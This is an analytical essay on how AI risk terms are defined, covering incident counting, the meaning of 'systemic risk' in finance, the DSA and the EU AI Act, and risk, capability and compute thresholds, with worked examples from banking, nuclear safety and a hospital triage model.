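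### Mislabelled harms in research

Some researchers mix the stages in a single list. Writing for AIAAIC, which collects reports of incidents and controversies involving AI, Pownall and Kanayama object to the Microsoft list that counts inadequate fail-safes as a harm. They also object to a 2023 paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch, which they say includes "security breaches" among types of harm, next to lost money and damaged reputations. They also write that a Google DeepMind paper on large language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably.

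The objection to breaches is weaker than the objection to fail-safes. A breach that exposes a patient's records may violate her right to privacy even if no one misuses them, and the OECD counts violations of human rights as harm. Whether a breach is a harm or only a cause of harm depends on what lawmakers or researchers have chosen to protect.

The clearest mistake concerns AIAAIC's own proposed taxonomy of harms. The International AI Safety Report, an expert survey prepared for the 2025 summit in Paris, cited it as a taxonomy of hazards. To an engineer, a wet floor is a hazard and a bone broken by slipping on it is a harm. Pownall and Kanayama add that a hazard is usually "a form of future threat", which doesn't match Guide 51 either, because a hazard such as a wet floor can already be present. They identify no decision that followed from the wrong citation. The error would matter to someone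 who used the taxonomy to look for causes, because it lists harms.

### One catalogue of 1,700 risks

The AI Risk Repository, a public database from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), combines many such lists. The team searched the literature for frameworks that classify AI risks, copied out each risk, and sorted the entries in two ways. The causal taxonomy classifies risks by how, when and why they arise, for instance before or after a system's release. The domain taxonomy groups them into 24 subdomains within seven areas, such as misinformation or privacy and security.

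The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, in August 2024, had about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks. The repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the fourth version in December 2025, with more than 1,700 categories. The additions it lists bring the number of frameworks to 74. The essay *1,725 Ways AI Could Go Wrong*, by akesha, puts the exact number of risks at 1,725 and the number of articles screened at 17,288.

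The essay describes two problems that the MIT team found in the frameworks, both named with terms borrowed from psychology. In a jingle fallacy, people use one word for different things. In one framework, "privacy" refers to a model revealing personal data from its training, and in another it refers to government mass surveillance. In a jangle fallacy, people use different words for the same thing. If one framework lists "data leakage" and another lists "memorisation of personal information", the catalogue may contain two entries for one danger.

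The total therefore counts the risk categories that authors have written down. The number of distinct dangers could be much smaller. The entries also come from different stages of the engineers' chain. Among the frameworks added in December 2025, one classifies 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, and another analyses possible catastrophes such as a sudden loss of control. Adding their categories together combines types of past incident with possible future events.

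Percentages drawn from the catalogue have the same weakness. According to akesha, 35% of the risks are intentional, 37% are unintentional and the rest are unclear. The essay concludes from this that most of the danger is harm nobody set out to cause. The figures don't support this, because 37% isn't a majority and a category's inclusion in the catalogue doesn't show how often the harm occurs or how bad it is. The catalogue might have six entries for a danger that has never materialised and only one that covers a thousand frauds.

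The catalogue is still useful as a checklist. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework in the first version missed about 30% of the risks identified across all the frameworks. A hospital that reads the merged list may find a danger its own assessors forgot, and the duplicates will only add some reading time.

### Two correct counts that move in opposite directions

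Differences in definition matter more for incident statistics, because people use them to judge whether safety is improving. Suppose the triage model ranks 400 patients too low in a year, every error could have harmed someone, and nurses catch 380 of the errors in time. Of the other twenty patients, fifteen come to no harm, three suffer avoidable pain, one is seriously injured and one dies. A database that includes near misses records 400 incidents. The OECD's definition gives five incidents and 395 hazards, the AI Act's gives two serious incidents, and California's gives none.

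No constant factor converts one count into another. Suppose the next version of the model makes 100 errors, but the nurses have come to trust it and catch only 60. If the 40 missed errors do harm at the same rate as before, ten patients are harmed, four of them seriously or fatally. The count with near misses has fallen by three quarters, while the OECD's count of incidents has doubled. The first count reflects the improvement in the model, and the second reflects the increased harm to patients.

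Even within one definition, it is unclear what counts as a single incident. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows an analyst to record the five harmed patients as five incidents or as one incident with five victims. The Commission's draft guidance gives a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender as an example of a reportable infringement of fundamental rights. A provider might file one report for such a system even if the system had unlawfully rejected 2,000 applicants, and a tally would count that report the same as one patient's death.

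The reporting route can also distort totals. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider that builds certain high-risk systems on its own general-purpose model reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. Adding the national totals to the AI Office's could therefore count some events twice. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of critical safety incidents from January 2027. The total could be zero even if model weights had been stolen several times, as long as nobody was hurt.

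Leaving out near misses also delays warnings. The European Commission describes serious-incident reporting as an early warning system, yet in the first year of the example the authorities would receive no report of the 380 errors that nurses caught. They would first learn of the model's weakness after a patient had died or suffered serious harm. The Commission defends a narrow duty by arguing that authorities could otherwise receive a stream of reports that call for no action. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and collect experience from their use, so the company that can correct the model may still learn of the near misses, although the authorities' count won't include them.

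The hospital's engineers can find out why the model confuses heart attacks with indigestion and retrain it without deciding whether the wrong ranking was a hazard or an incident. A hospital can also track its own progress if it keeps the same definition and looks for errors equally hard each year. But comparing databases requires the underlying records, which show what the system did, whether someone intervened, who was hurt and how badly. With those details for all 400 errors, an analyst could reproduce each of the totals.

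## Systemic risk: from bank failures to AI models

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that many banks will fail together, either because one bank's losses spread to others or because the same shock hits them all. The EU has since used the term in two digital laws, the Digital Services Act of 2022 and the AI Act, with a different meaning in each.

### How three banks fail together

Suppose bank A has lent €100 million, mostly to property developers. The money came from depositors (€85 million), from bank B (€10 million) and from A's shareholders, whose €5 million of capital absorbs losses first. Bank B has €6 million of capital and owes €8 million to bank C, which has €5 million of capital. Each bank must repay its depositors before its other lenders.

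If A loses €15 million on its property loans, the loss wipes out its capital and the remaining €85 million goes to depositors, so B gets nothing back. B's €10 million loss exceeds its capital, so B fails too and can repay only €4 million of its debt to C. C never lent to A, but its loss on the loan to B leaves it with €1 million of capital. Economists call this spread of losses through linked balance sheets contagion.

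Now suppose C also holds some property loans and loses €2 million on them when prices fall. C could survive either loss alone, but together they total €6 million, and all three banks fail. The shared dependence on property prices is a common exposure, which can bring down several banks even if they owe each other nothing.

The wider economy can suffer before the last bank fails. If regulators require €5 of capital for every €100 of loans, C's remaining €1 million of capital supports only €20 million of lending, so a bakery that has always repaid on time may lose its overdraft. The economists Adrian and Brunnermeier define systemic risk as the risk that distress at one institution or a group of them causes wider financial instability and distorts the supply of credit to the real economy. The EU regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010 also refers to serious consequences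 for the internal market and the real economy.

### Measuring the links with CoVaR

Value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank exceeds only with a small chosen probability, covers one bank at a time. Bank A's VaR is the same whether it borrowed from B or from a foreign pension fund. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, proposed a measure that does depend on such links. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system, given that a particular institution is in a particular state. If L is the system's loss, E is the institution's state and α is the chosen probability, then

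CoVaR_α(E) = min { x : P(L ≤ x | E) ≥ α }

To find how much a bank's distress matters, they compare two states:

ΔCoVaR_α(A) = CoVaR_α(A's loss equals its own VaR) − CoVaR_α(A's result is at its median)

In this example, α is 99%, A's 99% VaR is €15 million, and the system's loss is the total capital that the three banks lose. When A has a median year, property prices are steady and no bank loses capital in at least 99% of cases, so the CoVaR is zero. When A loses €15 million, there is an even chance that C's property loans go bad too. If they do, the banks lose 5 + 6 + 5 = €16 million of capital; otherwise they lose 5 + 6 + 4 = €15 million. The worse outcome has a probability far above 1%, so the CoVaR is €16 million and ΔCoVaR is 16 − 0 = €16 million.

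If A had borrowed from the pension fund instead, B would lose nothing and C would lose at most €2 million on its own property loans. ΔCoVaR would fall to €7 million, although A's VaR would stay the same. A didn't cause C's €2 million loss, but ΔCoVaR includes it because A and C tend to lose money at the same time. The measure therefore captures both contagion and common exposure without separating them.

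Adrian and Brunnermeier found that a bank's size, its leverage (its borrowing relative to its capital) and its use of short-term borrowing to fund long-term loans helped predict ΔCoVaR, as did booms in asset prices. Their forecast from the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that followed in the crisis of 2007–09. But economists haven't settled on one measure of systemic risk, and a 2012 survey by Bisias and colleagues covered 31 of them.

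### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies the term to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. It doesn't define systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out the four categories that these companies must assess instead:

- the spread of illegal content
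- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being

A video platform that recommends a false polling date to millions of voters would fall under the third category even if every other platform worked perfectly, no company failed and no losses passed between companies. This resembles systemic risk in finance mainly in its scale and in the way harm spreads, here from user to user with the help of recommendation algorithms.

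### Article 3(65) of the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

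High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

Which risks count as systemic depends largely on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues say can be read in three ways. On the first reading, a whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. Very little qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or spread disinformation. On the second, the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models, so help with biological weapons can qualify when a new model gives an attacker much more help than an old one. On the third and loosest, the risk need only come from something advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if older models do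 it too.

They would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the second reading prevails. That reading fits the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, also takes high-impact capabilities to exclude ordinary text or image generation. A danger that is severe but roughly equal in old and new models is therefore not a systemic risk under the Act. A model's risks can also stop being systemic when competitors release better models, even if people use the first model as before.

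| | Finance | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | The financial system and the links within it | One very large platform or search engine | One general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities |
| How harm spreads | Through debts between institutions and common exposures | Among users | From a model to the products built on it |
| Indicators | Measures such as ΔCoVaR, and the size and leverage of banks | Number of users, then four categories of harm | Capabilities, presumed above an amount of training computation |
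| Who must act | Supervisors, and banks under their rules | The platform or search engine | The model's provider |

In practice, the last row means that bank supervisors have to look at the whole system, because no single bank has the data to calculate how its failure would affect all the others. Under the two digital laws, the company assesses its own product and the Commission oversees the result. Hacker and colleagues cite similar criticism from Keller and colleagues and from Kutterer, who find that the AI Act's concepts of risk remain below the level of the whole system, and that its "systemic risk" is closer to precaution under uncertainty than to a known threat to stability.

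Other critics find the digital versions underspecified. Griffin objects that the AI Act combines technical risk, social risk and uncertainty in a single term, which makes systemic risk hard to measure. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe a "convergence problem" in which computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can each model a systemic risk properly and still reach incompatible results, with no agreed way to choose between them. Palumbo asks how much political discretion such a vague term gives regulators, since financial supervisors have had more explicit mandates and indicators.

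The European Systemic Risk Board's legal definition of systemic risk is also imprecise. It contains no formula and doesn't specify how serious the consequences must be. Financial supervisors can, however, measure definite quantities, such as capital lost or credit withdrawn. For AI models, no comparable unit covers both a distorted election and an act of discrimination.

### Four criteria and three cases

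Hacker and colleagues propose their own test, drawn from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. They ask how large and widespread the harm is, whether it damages society beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether it may be irreversible, and whether the system is so interconnected that failures can cascade unpredictably.

They also distinguish four levels at which such a failure can arise. At the first, many organisations depend on one model, so its errors appear in all of them at once. At the second, separate models fail together, perhaps because developers trained them on similar data. At the third, a model built into a large platform causes harm at scale, as when Grok produced sexual images of people on X without their consent. At the fourth, institutions build a model into their decisions, and its biases affect choices such as where a police force sends officers.

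The paper's first case is large-scale discrimination, which the DSA expressly covers. Under the AI Act, the paper has to show that this risk is specific to the most advanced models. The evidence is mixed, because some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to grow with size in some model families. The paper concludes that discrimination qualifies anyway, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. This is the weakest step in the argument, because wide use is a matter of reach, which Article 3(65) mentions separately from capabilities, and a cheap older model can also be very widely used.

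The second case is hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. Hacker and colleagues cite a comparison by Chelli and colleagues (2024) in which the rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. If better models make fewer errors, the problem can hardly be specific to them. A better model may still state its remaining errors more convincingly, but Hacker and colleagues think this provides only a narrow basis for covering hallucinations. The DSA covers them only when a very large platform or search engine uses the model.

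The paper's third case is environmental damage, which it argues is a systemic risk under the AI Act because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. The Act also requires that a systemic risk be able to spread from the model to products built on it, and the paper doesn't explain how environmental damage would do so.

All three cases pass the paper's own test. Its criteria would exclude isolated errors, such as ChatGPT's false statement connecting a Norwegian man to child murder. But almost any serious harm that is common enough could meet them, and a regulator would still need a way to rank the harms that qualify. The paper's clearest proposal, which doesn't depend on the criteria, is that legislators should define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and then state separately which companies have to act. A law could still exempt small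 developers to spare them the cost, without implying that their models are harmless.

### When every bank uses the same modest model

Suppose banks A, B and C owe each other nothing, but all use the same modest general-purpose AI model to value offices. The model overvalues them. When office prices fall, each bank loses €7 million, and all three fail because none has more than €6 million of capital. A financial supervisor would clearly call this common exposure a systemic risk. It probably isn't a systemic risk under the AI Act, because the danger comes from many firms relying on one model, and a more advanced model wouldn't necessarily make it worse.

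The Act's preamble is broader than its definition. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a model should also count as presenting systemic risk if its reach gives it a significant impact on the internal market. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, and the criteria in Annex XIII include the number of business users. The Commission might therefore designate the banks' model. But on Hacker and colleagues' reading, a designated model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, so the same obstacle applies.

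The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, warned in November 2024 that AI could make financial firms more dependent on a few suppliers and make markets move more closely together. EU financial law allows supervisors to oversee technology suppliers whose failure would disrupt financial services. This oversight addresses part of the problem for banks, but not for hospitals or employers that share a model.

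The think tank CERRE (2025) argues that the AI Act assumes a mostly straight line from model to system to user, whereas companies now combine several models in one product and build models on other models' outputs. An error could then reach a product by several routes, much as bank C lost money both through bank B and on its own property loans.

### How the drafters filled in the definition

The AI Act left the list of systemic risks to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. It had six types of systemic risk, which Latham & Watkins list as cyber offences; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.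 The law had been in force for more than three months when the EU AI Office asked contributors, in its survey on the draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which criteria make a risk systemic.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set out its drafters' own criteria for systemic risk. Some repeated Article 3(65), and others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it is fast, irreversible or "compounding or cascading". The drafters reduced the mandatory list of risks to five by treating automated AI research as part of the loss of human oversight, and they narrowed discrimination to illegal discrimination. A second list, of risks that companies only had to consider, included the danger that one failure could spread widely because a whole system depends on a few models. This resembled systemic risk in banking, but the final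 Code's list of risks does not mention it.

In the third draft, of March 2025, discrimination moved to the optional list. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, based an example company framework mainly on this draft. The framework lists the four remaining risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights group CDT, quotes the experts' explanation that other parts of the AI Act and other laws would address the optional risks better. CDT replies that these laws leave gaps. Most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, so if a company builds a product on a biased model and the product isn't high-risk, none of those protections apply. Even the provider of a high-risk hiring tool may be unable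 to correct a bias that comes from someone else's model. The DSA's duty to assess systemic risks applies only to very large platforms and search engines.

CDT also blamed a narrow reading of Article 3(65), under which a risk had to result from high-impact capabilities. It disputed the experts' conclusion even on that reading, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against it.

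The final Code, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025 according to CSET, kept the four mandatory risks. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* treats specificity to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, and cascading as only a contributing one. The order is nearly reversed in finance, where a bank with the most advanced trading software poses little systemic risk if its failure would affect nobody else.

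When companies look for further risks, they must still draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and the environment, but they have more room to decide that these don't qualify. The Code is still the most detailed guide to the term. As of October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research service.

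The drafts show that the definition affected the Code's text, and the final version cites Article 3(65) for its essential characteristics. The drafters also cited other existing laws as a reason for moving discrimination, so the definition may not have been decisive. The influential words were "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which have no counterpart in finance. If legislators had called the same thing "frontier risk", the experts could have drawn up the same list and CDT could have made the same objections. Critics would have lost only the argument that the Act misuses a banking term.

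### Whether the law has to follow finance

Legislators can define a term as they like, and courts apply the definition in the statute. Under the Code's glossary, the AI Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. The Act's definition of systemic risk also covers harms that finance's would not. For example, a single model that helps someone make a biological weapon could kill thousands without causing any other model or company to fail. The experts who led the work on the Code's safety chapter consider the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition, and they wrote the chapter for only about five to fifteen companies.

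This defence works only if the statute is clear. In a paper presented in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Theodoros Karathanasis finds ambiguity in the definition's overlapping terms, such as "high-impact" and "significant impact", and asks whether providers will exploit it. The experts who defended the narrow scope also asked the Commission to state that the duties cover only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", which suggests that the text had not settled the matter.

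Recital 118 of the AI Act also links the two digital laws. When a very large platform or search engine builds in a general-purpose model, the company is presumed to meet the AI Act's risk duties if it follows the DSA's. This doesn't apply if the model presents significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. A search engine with a built-in chatbot may therefore have dealt with election misinformation under the DSA but still have to assess whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Its lawyers have to compare the two laws' meanings of "systemic risk" to find out which duties remain.

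## Threshold: a tolerated level of harm, a test result or a legal trigger

In writing about AI, "threshold" can mean a level of risk, a level of ability, an amount of computation or a preliminary legal question. These are easy to confuse because something changes for a company at each one, but only a risk threshold is defined by how much harm people are willing to accept.

If a company trained a model that answers questions about viruses, four people might ask different questions to decide whether it is over the threshold. A safety engineer would ask whether the model adds more to the yearly chance of a deadly outbreak than society will tolerate. A member of the company's safety team would ask whether, in tests, the model can guide a biology student through laboratory steps she could not complete without it. A compliance officer would ask how many operations the training took. The company's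 lawyer would ask whether the law covers the model at all.

In law, a threshold question is one that a court settles before considering who is right. For example, the main US law against discrimination at work covers only employers with at least fifteen employees. If a firm has fourteen, a worker's claim under that law fails, and the court never decides whether the firm discriminated. The fifteen-employee minimum does not set a tolerable level of discrimination.

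| Term | What someone has to establish | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | Whether the risk is acceptable or needs reducing |
| Capability threshold | How well the model performs in tests | Whether the developer must apply the stronger safeguards it promised |
| Compute threshold | The number of operations used in training | Whether certain legal duties begin |
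| Threshold question | Whether the facts fall within a rule | Whether the court applies the rule |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats training compute as a rough guide to a model's capabilities, and capabilities as a rough guide to the harm it may cause. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk but less informative about harm, and compute is easier to measure and less informative still. A model's danger also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared, which neither capability tests nor counts of training operations measure.

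### Starr's limits for nuclear power

Chauncey Starr, who worked on commercial nuclear power, greatly influenced engineers' numerical limits on risk. In 1969 he tried to estimate from accident statistics how much risk the American public accepted. He suggested that people tolerate voluntary risks, such as those of a sport, about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

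*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reworked Starr's data and got different curves. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit. Starr's curve for involuntary risks rested on four points, and he had assigned no benefit to one of them, natural hazards. The other three gave roughly a sixth power. The benefits were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen noted that Starr had attached proper caveats, but concluded that the results depended too heavily on the assumptions. A regulator could not set a limit from accident records alone.

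Starr later proposed limits directly, while at the Electric Power Research Institute. *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Starr, 1981) suggested an upper bound of about 10^-4 deaths a year per person, comparable to the ordinary risks of living, and a much lower design target of 10^-8. Engineers would aim for the target, and the gap between the two figures would allow for errors in their estimates.

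One of these figures in Starr's abstract doesn't match its explanation. The abstract correctly equates 10^-4 with 100 deaths a year per million people, but it equates 10^-8 with 0.1 deaths a year per million, and 10^-8 × 1,000,000 is 0.01. In a city of a million people, 0.01 means one death a century and 0.1 means one a decade. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) quotes the mismatched pair from Starr's abstract in a footnote, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history of the subject, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), quotes it too.

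The exponent is probably right and the rate wrong. *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, RAND Corporation, 1982) listed Starr's goal as 10^-8 the year after he proposed it. Starr also described the target as about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. That is 10^-8 if natural hazards kill one person in a million each year, and 10^-7 if they kill one in 100,000.

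Solomon and Nelson's survey covered about ninety proposed criteria for nuclear safety and found little consensus. For the yearly risk of death to someone living at the edge of a reactor site, the proposals ranged from 10^-8 to 10^-4, a factor of ten thousand. Some proposals that differed by orders of magnitude had equally plausible justifications. Several proposals for the acceptable frequency of reactor core melts came with no stated reason.

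The Commission chose to compare reactor risk with everyday risk. In 1983 it adopted goals for a two-year trial. One was that, for people living within a mile of a plant, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill five people in 10,000 each year, the limit is five in ten million. This turns a risk tolerance, a judgement about what people will bear, into a risk threshold, a figure that an engineer can compare with an estimate.

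In US aviation, according to Koessler and colleagues, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 10^-4 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10^-6. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is "reasonably practicable".

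### From a tolerated risk to a safety integrity level

An engineer designing one valve can't do much with a limit on deaths per year. Safety integrity levels (SILs) turn such a limit into a requirement for a single protective system, graded from 1 to 4. For a system that stands idle until something goes wrong, the level depends on how often it fails when needed. Khlaaf and West give the bands:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the system reduces risk |
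|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

In a hypothetical chemical plant, the pressure in a tank rises dangerously about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An automatic system must then open a valve, and if the system fails, the tank explodes. The regulator will tolerate a risk of death of 10^-5 a year for the plant's nearest neighbour, and an explosion would have a one-in-five chance of killing that neighbour. The tolerable rate of explosions is therefore 10^-5 ÷ 0.2 = 5 × 10^-5 a year, or one in 20,000 years.

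The accident rate is the number of demands a year multiplied by the probability that the system fails on each one. So

maximum probability of failure = tolerable accident rate ÷ demand rate = (5 × 10^-5) ÷ 0.1 = 5 × 10^-4

The system may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, or 0.05%, which falls in the band for SIL 3. The engineer has to specify this figure as well as the level, because a system that fails on 0.09% of demands also meets SIL 3 but would allow nearly twice the tolerable rate of explosions in this plant.

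Khlaaf and West offer the levels as examples of risk thresholds. Strictly, a level describes a system's reliability, and the resulting risk depends on where a company installs it. The same valve with the same SIL would allow ten times as many explosions if the pressure rose once a year instead of once a decade. Engineers also use a stand-in for harm in their daily work, but anyone who doubts it can trace the division back to the 10^-5 that the regulator chose.

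### Counting operations

Developers can estimate the computation needed to train a language model with a simple rule. If N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on), then

training computation ≈ 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP)

For each token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four are used to work out how to adjust the parameters.

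Training a model with 10^11 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 at which the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Training it on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption applies. The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The model reaches the threshold at about 1.67 × 10^13 tokens, but its abilities don't change in any particular way at that point.

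Neither total is a level of harm. A US executive order of 2023 required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's law on frontier developers also uses 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore above the European threshold but below California's, though it is equally dangerous in both places. Much like the fifteen-employee minimum in the discrimination law, these numbers determine whether a set of duties applies, and the assessment of danger comes afterwards.

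Training compute is a crude measure, but it is easy to calculate and available early. A company plans the number of parameters and tokens before training, so a regulator can know which models to watch before they exist, whereas a capability test requires an existing model. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve scrutiny and some precautions, such as better security. They advise against using the thresholds to decide whether a company may release a model, and they approve of the AI Act and the former US order for mostly respecting this limit.

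A filter's false alarms do little harm, since the developer of a harmless model above the line only has to do some unnecessary testing. Misses are more serious, because a company could train a small model on specialised data about viruses, stay well below 10^25 operations and produce something more dangerous than a general chatbot above the line. The filter works only as long as the most dangerous abilities appear first in the models that take the most computation to train.

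### What the companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks. According to the UK government, which co-hosted the summit, the frameworks would set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". A company that could not keep the risks below its thresholds would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". An update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

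The commitments allowed companies to define their thresholds through model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. A company that publishes only a list of dangerous abilities has therefore done what it promised, although a nuclear engineer might expect "intolerable" to refer to a figure such as Starr's 10^-4. The governments' agreement at Seoul also mixed the terms. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations would develop "shared risk thresholds", which included agreeing on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks.

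By June 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy that based thresholds mostly on capabilities, requiring stronger safeguards for models with particular abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI called its levels "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues point out that it defined them by what a model can do, not by the likelihood or severity of harm. They suppose that OpenAI chose the name because it wanted the levels to keep risk acceptable.

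OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 described severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it gave no probability above which the company would regard such harm as intolerable. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published three months later, also starts with model capabilities. Companies that sign it must use these to define tiers of systemic risk, and they may add estimates of risk.

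Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can help a biology student make a dangerous virus. The company can test for this ability, but the test doesn't measure how many students would try, how many would succeed or how many people would die, so two companies with identical wording could be accepting very different risks. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting these thresholds focused more on whether an ability could cause large-scale harm than on how likely it was to do so. The researchers thought this could make the thresholds too strict, since attackers may not get access to the model and society may improve its defences.

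The Seoul negotiators listed both kinds of threshold in one sentence, and companies chose the option they could carry out. The text doesn't show that anyone confused the two. If the commitments had said "capability limits" throughout, the companies' frameworks would probably look much the same, but readers would have had less reason to think that somebody had decided how much risk is tolerable.

### Khlaaf and West's objection

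Khlaaf and West think the missing decision has serious consequences. They are from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and their paper mainly covers military uses and critical infrastructure.

Starr recommended that in a democracy, technologists should measure a risk and leave the political process to decide how much of it to bear. He considered a society autocratic if its experts also made that decision. He also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On an individual scale, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. On a societal scale, harm is judged by its total and by the chance of a disaster with many victims. He thought democracies use a mixture of the two scales, while autocracies and military organisations put too much weight on the societal one.

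Legislatures and international bodies have not agreed on a tolerable level of risk for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and organisations devoted to "AI safety" have decided this themselves. They say these groups invoke a race with China and speculative risks to human existence to justify rapid adoption, and so accept more danger to soldiers and civilians than older rules would permit. They add that the companies' influence over government goes well beyond the advisory role that scientists had in nuclear policy.

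Khlaaf and West call the accompanying change in vocabulary "safety revisionism". Companies use the terms "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but replace the established methods with evaluations of a model's general abilities. Engineers assess a particular system in a particular setting. Aviation authorities, for instance, certify a design against requirements for that type of aircraft and have no test for vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West complain that frontier safety frameworks instead make claims such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability. No one could test such a claim the way engineers can test whether a valve fails less than once in 2,000 demands.

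Khlaaf and West also reject the argument that an AI system is safe enough if it makes no more mistakes than the average person doing the same job. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways, so a system can match the human error rate and still create dangers that nobody has planned for. If a human analyst and a model each misidentify one target in a hundred, an army may have learned to catch the analyst's mistakes but have no way to catch the model's.

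Their most specific complaint concerns Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which provided for "a robustness target set based on a safety case". In engineering, a safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Khlaaf and West object that basing the target on the safety case reverses the order of work, in which society first decides how much harm it will tolerate, analysts derive a target from that tolerance, and the safety case then shows that the system meets the target. If the company derives the target from the safety case, it sets the standard it will be checked against. In the chemical plant, the valve's manufacturer would choose the target of one failure in 2,000 after testing the valve.

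The wording came from the first version of the framework, published in May 2024. Google DeepMind rewrote that part in February 2025, too early to be a response to Khlaaf and West, whose paper cites the framework as of April 2025. In the new version, the safety case assesses whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and a governance body within the company reviews it before general release. This is closer to the order used in engineering, which resolves the objection about sequence. The larger objection remains because the company still decides what "adequate" means.

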